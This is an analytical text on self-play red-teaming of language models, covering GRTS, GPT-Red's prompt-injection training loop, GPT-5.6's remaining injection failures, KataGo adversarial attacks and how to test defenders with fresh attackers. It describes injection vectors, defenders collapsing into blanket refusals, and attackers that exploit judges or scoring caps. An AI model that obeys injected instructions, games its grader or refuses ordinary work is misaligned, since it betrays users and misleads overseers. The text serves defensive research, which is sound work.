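The Red-teaming Game of Ma and colleagues is a conversation with three exchanges. The first prompt comes from a dataset, and the attacker writes the other two prompts. Another model scores each exchange for toxicity, with positive scores for harmful replies and negative scores for safe ones. The attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's. All the models have three billion parameters.

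The team's solver, GRTS, follows the double-oracle steps and targets an approximate Nash equilibrium. In each round, it trains a new attacker on roughly 20,000 conversations with defenders from the pool, then trains a new defender in the same way. Every new attacker starts from the same fine-tuned model rather than the previous attacker, so it may find a different kind of attack.

Ma and colleagues report that the players' combined exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the toxicity scale over 15 rounds, and conclude that GRTS reached the equilibrium. But their formulas choose the best response only from models already in the pool. In the shop example, this measure would be zero even for the pool that missed the poem.

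The pseudocode for this measurement also uses an even mix of the saved models instead of the solved mix. That would explain why the total is above zero, since no saved model could gain anything against an exact solution of the pool. On this reading, the fall from 6.2 to 0.8 means that an average saved model became harder for the other saved models to beat. It does not limit how well an attacker from outside the pool could do.

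The convergence proof has a similar gap. It applies when each player moves towards a best response in shrinking steps, the variety bonus fades to zero, and the errors average out. It assumes nearly exact best responses, which 15 rounds of reinforcement learning on a language model may not produce.

A stronger result comes from pairing GRTS's models with specialists that had trained against a single fixed opponent:

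| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Specialist trained against it | −9.65 |
| From GRTS | The same specialist defender | +7.43 |
| Specialist | Fixed defender it trained against | +10.02 |
| The same specialist attacker | From GRTS | −6.90 |

Each specialist easily beat the opponent it had trained against but lost to an unfamiliar one. This supports training against a pool, although it doesn't show how the GRTS models would perform against specialists trained to beat them.

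GRTS's defenders also became much safer. The share of opening prompts that drew a harmful reply fell from 52% to 1%, and attacks later in the conversation succeeded about 10% of the time at the end of training. Some of this improvement probably came from refusing too much. The game's reward has no term for helpfulness, so a defender that refuses everything is optimal. Ma and colleagues saw their defenders settle into a stock refusal, and when they tried to filter out refusals by their wording, the defenders found other ways to refuse. Training also included an ordinary text-prediction objective to preserve the model's general abilities.

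The toxicity model strongly affected training. With a version trained on 30,000 examples instead of 300,000, the process was much less stable and the attacks were more repetitive. Even with the better version, the two sides' rewards oscillated moderately. The toxicity model could also misjudge harmless text. It gave a high toxicity score to a pair of ordinary political headlines that another widely used detector did not flag. At an equilibrium under such a model, the defender could end up avoiding harmless topics.

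Ma and colleagues also report that the spread of results between saved models grew and then shrank. They take this as a sign that early strategies beat each other in a cycle and later gave way to stronger play. But the spread would also grow if some models were better than others overall, as in the number game, which has no cycles.

### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means placing instructions where a model will read them and obey them against its developer's or user's wishes. An indirect injection sits in outside material, such as an email or web page that an AI agent opens during a task. A direct injection comes from a user who tries to override the developer's instructions. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, give these steps for each iteration of training:

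1. The system picks a task and one of several defenders.
2. It picks a harmful goal, such as leaking a password, and a place where the attacker may write, usually the output of one tool.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on that defender through a testing tool, then submits one attack.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
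5. The defender works on its task with the submitted attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and also completes the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The two players' rewards are usually not exact opposites. If the shop's assistant ignores an instruction hidden in a supplier's email but writes a useless summary of the email, both players fail. Separate rewards stop the defender from scoring well by giving up on every task, but, as in AdvGame, they also mean that an equilibrium would not necessarily limit the harm from attackers with other aims. For some direct injections, where a program can check whether the defender broke a rule, the rewards are often exact opposites.

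The testing tool lets the attacker adapt to a defender without changing its own parameters. In the small games, a defender was more likely to reach its own Stackelberg point when the attacker responded quickly. An attacker that searches for a weakness before each submission should have a similar effect, because the defender learns from an attack already tuned to its current behaviour. The size of this effect depends on how close the search comes to a best response. With the same number of queries, refining an attack step by step succeeded more often than independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

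The attacker in the main run started from GPT-5.5, and its opponents included OpenAI's most robust earlier models. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues aimed to produce stronger attackers and more robust defenders, and they don't name an equilibrium as their target. They use a varied group of defenders but don't describe solving a payoff table to decide how often to use each one, so the double-oracle guarantee wouldn't apply to GPT-Red even with perfect best responses.

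### Why several defenders keep attacks varied

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, encouraged it to look for each defender's weakness.

The shop's table shows how this can work. Suppose the attacker meets two assistants equally often, one with each guard. An attacker that can't tell them apart does best by always asking for a poem, which succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker that can test the assistant first does better by keeping two tricks. It averages 80% by using a poem against the role-play guard (100%) and role-play against the translation guard (60%).

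Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor them. Because none of the defenders was learning, the variety in the attacks came from differences between the defenders. This fits Tava's finding that attacks narrowed against a single defender whether or not it was learning. A developer who wants varied attacks may gain more by adding different defenders than by updating one defender more often.

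This variety also differs from the randomising that an equilibrium can require. At the shop's equilibrium, the attacker chooses randomly among its tricks because it can't see which guard the defender has drawn. GPT-Red's attacker varies its attacks because it can investigate its opponent, and it might still use only one attack against any given defender.

### Waves and the cross-play table

To study the dynamics more closely, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments on direct injections, with a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender. The attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly. They match the dips to moments when the defender learned to block the current strategy, after which the attacker switched to another. Tava's defender, by contrast, barely weakened the attacks it had just trained on.

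Waves like these could come from a cycle, in which the attacker returns to old attacks as the defender forgets them, or from a series of new attacks. The team's reading of the attacks supports the second explanation, because simple attacks appeared early and some of the stronger, more complex ones appeared only later.

The cross-play table is better evidence against a simple cycle, because later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved defender. A cycle in the shop's original two-trick game would not produce this pattern. Suppose a run saves one defender that always guards against translation and another that guards against role-play 40% of the time. Role-play succeeds 60% of the time against the first defender and 40% against the second, while translation succeeds 40% of the time against the first and 60% against the second. If the attacker switched tricks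 in either direction, the later attacker would do worse than the earlier one against one of these defenders.

The table can't rule out a cycle masked by a general improvement. If better writing raised the attacker's success rate against every defender by 30 points over the run, while a rotation between tricks moved it up and down by two or three points, later attackers would still do better than earlier ones in almost every comparison. The table also wouldn't reveal a cycle longer than the run.

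A steadily rising table also doesn't mean that training reached an equilibrium. If a later attacker beats a saved defender more often than the attacker that trained alongside it, the original pair wasn't at equilibrium, because the attacker could have improved. The final attacker has no successor in the table, so the table doesn't show whether it had stopped improving. In the number game, a table of wins, ties and losses would be perfectly regular while the players kept moving to higher numbers, because a higher number beats every opponent that a lower one beats. But a new opponent could always beat them until they reached the highest number.

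### Does the attacker need to learn?

Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model that wrote attacks from instructions, a similar frozen model that also had the testing tool, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Robustness to direct injections from outside the training set rose fairly steadily during self-play, faster than with either frozen attacker, and ended higher.

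This evidence is useful because the test attacks didn't come from the attacker used in training, so the defender hadn't just learned to beat one familiar opponent. The comparison is also fairer than the one for Self-RedTeam, where the defender-only runs had no attacker at all. But the frozen models had no special training in writing attacks, so the result shows only that training against a trained attacker works better than training against an untrained one. The team would need to train an attacker, freeze it, and use it to train a new defender to find out whether the attacker has to keep learning alongside the defender.

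The team also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to repeat one strategy. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, but the finding agrees with the results for Ma and colleagues' specialists.

### GPT-5.6 and its remaining failures

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, was not one of the defenders in these self-play experiments. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 learned from attacks that GPT-Red generated after finishing its own training. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that the public can't use its attacking skills.

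Training GPT-5.6 was half a round of double oracle, in which the defender learned to respond to an attacker that had already been trained. The other half would be training a new attacker against GPT-5.6. OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several previous models and plans to train stronger attackers. Together, the releases therefore form a slow alternating game, but the robustness of any one release is weak evidence of whether that game is converging.

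GPT-Red is a demanding opponent. In a copy of a public red-teaming competition, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.6 resisted it much better than earlier models did, though the failure rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.6's failure rate |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red, competition scenarios | Under 4% |
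| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Known injections through search and function calls | 9.0% |
| Especially strong attacks, and datasets and domains absent from training | 11% to just under 50% |

The figures for GPT-Red's direct injections and for search and function calls are for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the search and function-call result and reports that GPT-5.4 failed 30.3% of the time on the same test. GPT-5.1 had failed 94.8% of the time on attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning.

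OpenAI made the tests in the last row deliberately hard. It sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept whole datasets out of training, along with every task in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 became more robust to these attacks during training even though it never saw them, so it learned more than how to recognise particular prompts. Wallace and colleagues warn that noisy labels and ambiguous tasks can keep any model from a perfect score, so some of the remaining failures may be grading errors.

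As in the shop, repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, at least one of 25 would succeed 53% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the competition-style test left out the safeguards around the deployed model, so the risk to a real product could be quite different.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human testers had written for the competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success. The testers had been attacking older models and could not adapt to this one. GPT-Red's results are more informative because it could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 through the testing tool, but its parameters had not been updated to exploit the new model.

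The gains don't seem to come from refusing more. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities were unaffected, and that it tested specifically for unnecessary refusals. The gains also didn't extend to the system card's test of jailbreaks that adapt over several turns, where GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks that use images, and the team plans to expand all three. Wallace and colleagues state that robustness "remains far from solved".

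## Testing a trained defender with a newly trained attacker

When a defender beats its training partner, either the defender is strong or the partner has stopped finding good attacks. A developer can investigate by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it, as Timbers and colleagues did in smaller games. The harm either attacker causes is only a lower bound on the harm a best response could cause, so neither attacker's failures can show that the defender is minimax.

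### A partner at 5% and a new attacker at 60%

Suppose the shop's assistant leaks the discount code in 5% of attacks by the last attacker it trained against. The developer then freezes the assistant and trains a new attacker under the same rules, and this attacker succeeds 60% of the time. The same judge scores both attackers on the same unseen test goals, with one attempt per goal.

5% is a fair estimate of the leak rate if the public attacks the way the partner does, but it is only a lower bound on the worst-case leak rate.

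The new attacker's result raises that lower bound to 60%. It also shows that the partner could have gained at least 55 percentage points by changing its attack, so the pair was far from a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game. But the assistant could still be the best one the shop can build. In the original two-trick game, the better of the two fixed guards also leaked 60% of the time in the worst case. To rule out minimax, the developer would need another assistant whose worst case is below 60%. Training attackers can't prove that such an assistant exists, because a stronger attacker might still be found.

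Retraining the assistant against the new attacker provides some evidence about whether the first assistant was minimax. If the leak rate falls to 10%, a better reply to that attacker exists. If a third attacker then succeeds 60% of the time against the retrained assistant, the retraining may only have replaced one weakness with another. If several more attackers, with larger budgets, never succeed more than 20% of the time, the first assistant probably wasn't minimax.

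What the test shows also depends on where the new attacker starts. If further training of the original attacker quickly raises its success rate, that attacker wasn't at even a local best response. That rules out a strict local Nash point and a strict local minimax point, and the same check would detect the spurious rest point in Game C. If only an attacker trained from a fresh start does better, the original training may have found a local solution and missed a better attack elsewhere.

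### Nine rounds of Go

Go suits this test because one player's win is the other's loss and the rules determine the winner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to protect KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

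The best-known attack on KataGo comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. Amateurs can beat this attacker, but it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. One author, a Go expert, learned to win with the same attack without a computer's help.

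Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The team then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it. The attacker could query the defender's network but couldn't see its weights.

The ninth defender seemed secure against its training partner, the eighth attacker, winning about 97% of their training games at 300 visits. It also beat the earlier attackers. The team then tested it with three attackers that it had never faced:

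| New attacker | Starting point | Training compute, as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | Eighth-round attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| "Atari" attacker | Early attacker that didn't use rings | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| "Stall" attacker | Original ring attacker | 9% | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

The compute figures include training the models that each attacker started from. The Atari and Stall attackers are the more independent tests, because neither had trained against the eight earlier defenders.

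The same network plays a different strategy when it searches more, so each visit count has its own exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often and draws are impossible, a minimax player loses at most half its games to any opponent. The defender lost more than half at 512 and 4,096 visits, so it wasn't minimax at either setting. Its 42% loss rate at 65,536 visits is below that limit and doesn't prove that it wasn't minimax there. However, the team found that its attackers won by inducing game-losing blunders that an amateur would avoid and a subgame-perfect player would never make.

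No one expected KataGo to have reached an equilibrium of Go. Even the original KataGo, which had no special defence, beat the ninth defender in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. It is more worrying that such weak players could beat the defender after so little training.

### Why the defence didn't carry over

All the attackers in the nine rounds used rings, as did the Atari and Stall attackers. The rings differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but what the defenders learned about one variation didn't generalize well to the others.

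Tseng and colleagues tested whether the vulnerability came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining local patterns. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and a new attacker beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 visits. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only opponents like itself may rarely explore the positions attackers exploit. Compute also limited the variety of attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders.

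KataGo's official training shows that old attacks can be a misleading test. In February 2024, its developer added positions from two recent attackers to the training data. One attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other's fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues trained an older ring attacker further against the May 2024 version, using less than 1% of the compute used to train that version. The retrained attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

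These experiments don't cover the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that May. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker succeeded against it 24% of the time, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. Both networks were small and trained on human games. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker, so their result is comparable to the fall from 65% to 3% in KataGo and doesn't limit how often a new attacker could succeed.

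### Measuring exploitability in other games

In smaller games, an exact solver can replace the trained attacker. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses solvers to check programs that learn through self-play in Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a grid. It defines perfect play as making an optimal move from every legal position, which is essentially the subgame-perfect standard, so a program can win most of its games without playing perfectly.

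In larger games, researchers estimate exploitability by training opponents. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports on Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers trained new opponents to exploit each of several saved versions of Solly. These opponents earned about 1.0 unit per round against a version saved after 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against later versions. Solly had become harder for this type of opponent to exploit, but its true exploitability may have fallen by less than three quarters, because the later versions could have weaknesses that this training method misses.

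### New attackers for language models

A developer could run the test on a language model as follows:

1. Freeze the defender and fix the rules, including the number of turns and attempts.
2. Divide the harmful goals into one set for training, one for choosing the best checkpoint and one for the final test.
3. Train several attackers from different starting points, such as the old partner, an untrained model and an attacker from another project.
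4. Run the same training against the original, undefended model to check that the method can find weaknesses.
5. Report the best attacker's success rate on the final test set, along with the compute used.

AdvGRPO already includes most of what is needed to test a defender with a new attacker, since its attackers first train against a frozen model. *Learning to Attack and Defend* also describes a further stage, in which an attacker that has learned to write single-message attacks then learns attacks over several turns. Running this training again on the final defender would be a new-attacker test. The test could take little compute, since Tava's attacker needed only 24 updates to reach a 67% success rate against an untrained Phi-4-mini.

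Self-RedTeam's adaptive tests searched for prompts without training a new attacker model. Paulus and colleagues came closer to a test with a newly trained attacker by using AdvGame's trained attacker against Self-RedTeam's defender. With ten attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on 40.9% of HarmBench requests, compared with 11.3% against AdvGame's own defender.

If attempts were independent and every request equally hard, a success rate of 5% per attempt would be enough to produce the 40.9%. The gap between that figure and the end of Self-RedTeam's training, when almost all the defender's replies were harmless, may therefore be smaller than it looks. AdvGame's attacker hadn't trained against this defender, so an attacker that had might do better.

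The new attacker must also play the same game as the old partner. Against AdvGame's defender, GCG succeeded more than twice as often as AdvGame's own attacker, but it used strings that the KL penalty discourages. To test for the regularised equilibrium, the developer has to apply the same penalty to the new attacker and compare penalised scores. To estimate harm after release, the developer should remove the penalty, since the public isn't subject to it. Similarly, where the players have separate rewards, the developer must give the new attacker the old partner's reward to test for a Nash equilibrium.

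Wallace and colleagues saw that attackers trained against one fixed defender had narrow skill. That is a drawback in a general-purpose attacker, but a new-attacker test needs an attacker specialised against the defender being tested. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many published language-model defences that had done well in their original tests failed against attacks adapted to them.

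### Judge errors and failed searches

If the judge misses real leaks, the true success rate is higher than the measured one, so the lower bound still holds. False alarms can make the bound too high.

Suppose the judge catches 80% of real leaks and wrongly flags 5% of safe replies. If the attacker's measured success rate is 60%, its true rate is (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 73%. But an attacker that trains on the judge's verdicts may learn to trigger false alarms. If the judge still catches 80% of leaks but flags half of the safe replies to this attacker's prompts, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50), or about 33%. The developer should therefore have people check a sample of the new attacker's successes instead of relying on error rates measured on ordinary prompts.

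Even in Go, automatic scoring caused problems during training. To save compute, Tseng and colleagues capped the length of games and scored the board at that point. One attacker learned to prolong games, possibly to reach the cap while an unfinished position favoured it. At one point, 59% of its games reached the cap. Counting these games as losses cut the share to 22%, and a heavier penalty then eliminated the problem.

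A new attacker may fail because its search was too limited, even if the defender is not robust. In the Go experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the defenders they trained on, but the ninth attacker later beat all three defenders. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck on weak strategies.

More compute doesn't reliably solve this. The original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) and then suddenly found a strategy that worked. An attacker that started from KataGo's own network showed no improvement in 50 million training steps, so the team abandoned the attempt.

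Language-model attackers may also explore only a few ideas. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone, its attacks were scattered at first but later converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even though the 1,000 requests it had to rewrite varied. Repeating the search helps if the runs explore different attacks. If each independent run had a 30% chance of finding a serious weakness, five runs would all miss it 17% of the time, and ten would 3% of the time. Runs that differ only in their random seed may fail for the same reason, so it is also worth changing the starting model.

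### What each test can distinguish

The table applies when the game is zero-sum and the differences are too large to be due to chance or judge errors. The speed-ratio test also requires small training steps.

| Test | If the result changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| New attacker, defender frozen | More harm rules out Nash and defender-led points for the pair. An attacker-led point is still possible. | The pair may be at a Nash or defender-led point, or the search may have failed. |
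| Retrained defender, attacker frozen | Less harm rules out Nash and attacker-led points. A defender-led point is still possible. | The pair may be at a Nash or attacker-led point, or the defender's training may have stalled. |
| Replay of old attacks | If old attacks work again, the defender has forgotten defences, perhaps as part of a cycle. | The defender still resists these attacks. New attacks may still work. |
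| Cross-play table | If later versions do worse against some earlier opponents, the run may be cycling or forgetting. | Steady improvement is evidence against a simple cycle, but doesn't establish any equilibrium. |
| Changed speed ratio, same checkpoint | If training moves away, the checkpoint isn't a strict local Nash point. | A strict local Nash point is possible, but so are others that are stable at the ratios tested. |
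| Repeated seeds | Different endpoints suggest several rest points, cycling or unfinished training. | The outcome is repeatable, but may still be spurious. |

The two freezing tests are most useful together. If only the attacker can gain, the pair may be at an attacker-led point, as in Game B. If only the defender can gain, it may be at a defender-led point, as in Game A. If both can gain, the pair is at none of these solutions, and training may be unfinished, cycling or stuck at a spurious rest point. If neither can gain, a Nash equilibrium becomes more plausible, depending on how thorough both searches were. Imperfect training makes both players' possible gains look smaller than they are, so the pair tends to look closer to equilibrium than it is.

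Changing the speed ratio can help tell the local solutions apart. A checkpoint that is stable only when the attacker learns quickly is probably defender-led, and one that is stable only when the attacker learns slowly is probably attacker-led. Game C's spurious point is stable only at ratios between two limits, so testing a single new ratio could fail to reveal that it is spurious.

Testing for subgame perfection requires looking at individual prompts. The developer can collect successful prompts from the new attacker and retrain the defender on them. If the retrained defender gives better replies to those prompts without getting worse on any others, the original replies weren't optimal, which rules out subgame-perfect equilibrium. If it does get worse on other prompts, there may be a trade-off like the one between the shop's two guards, and the original defender could still be minimax among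 the networks the developer can train.
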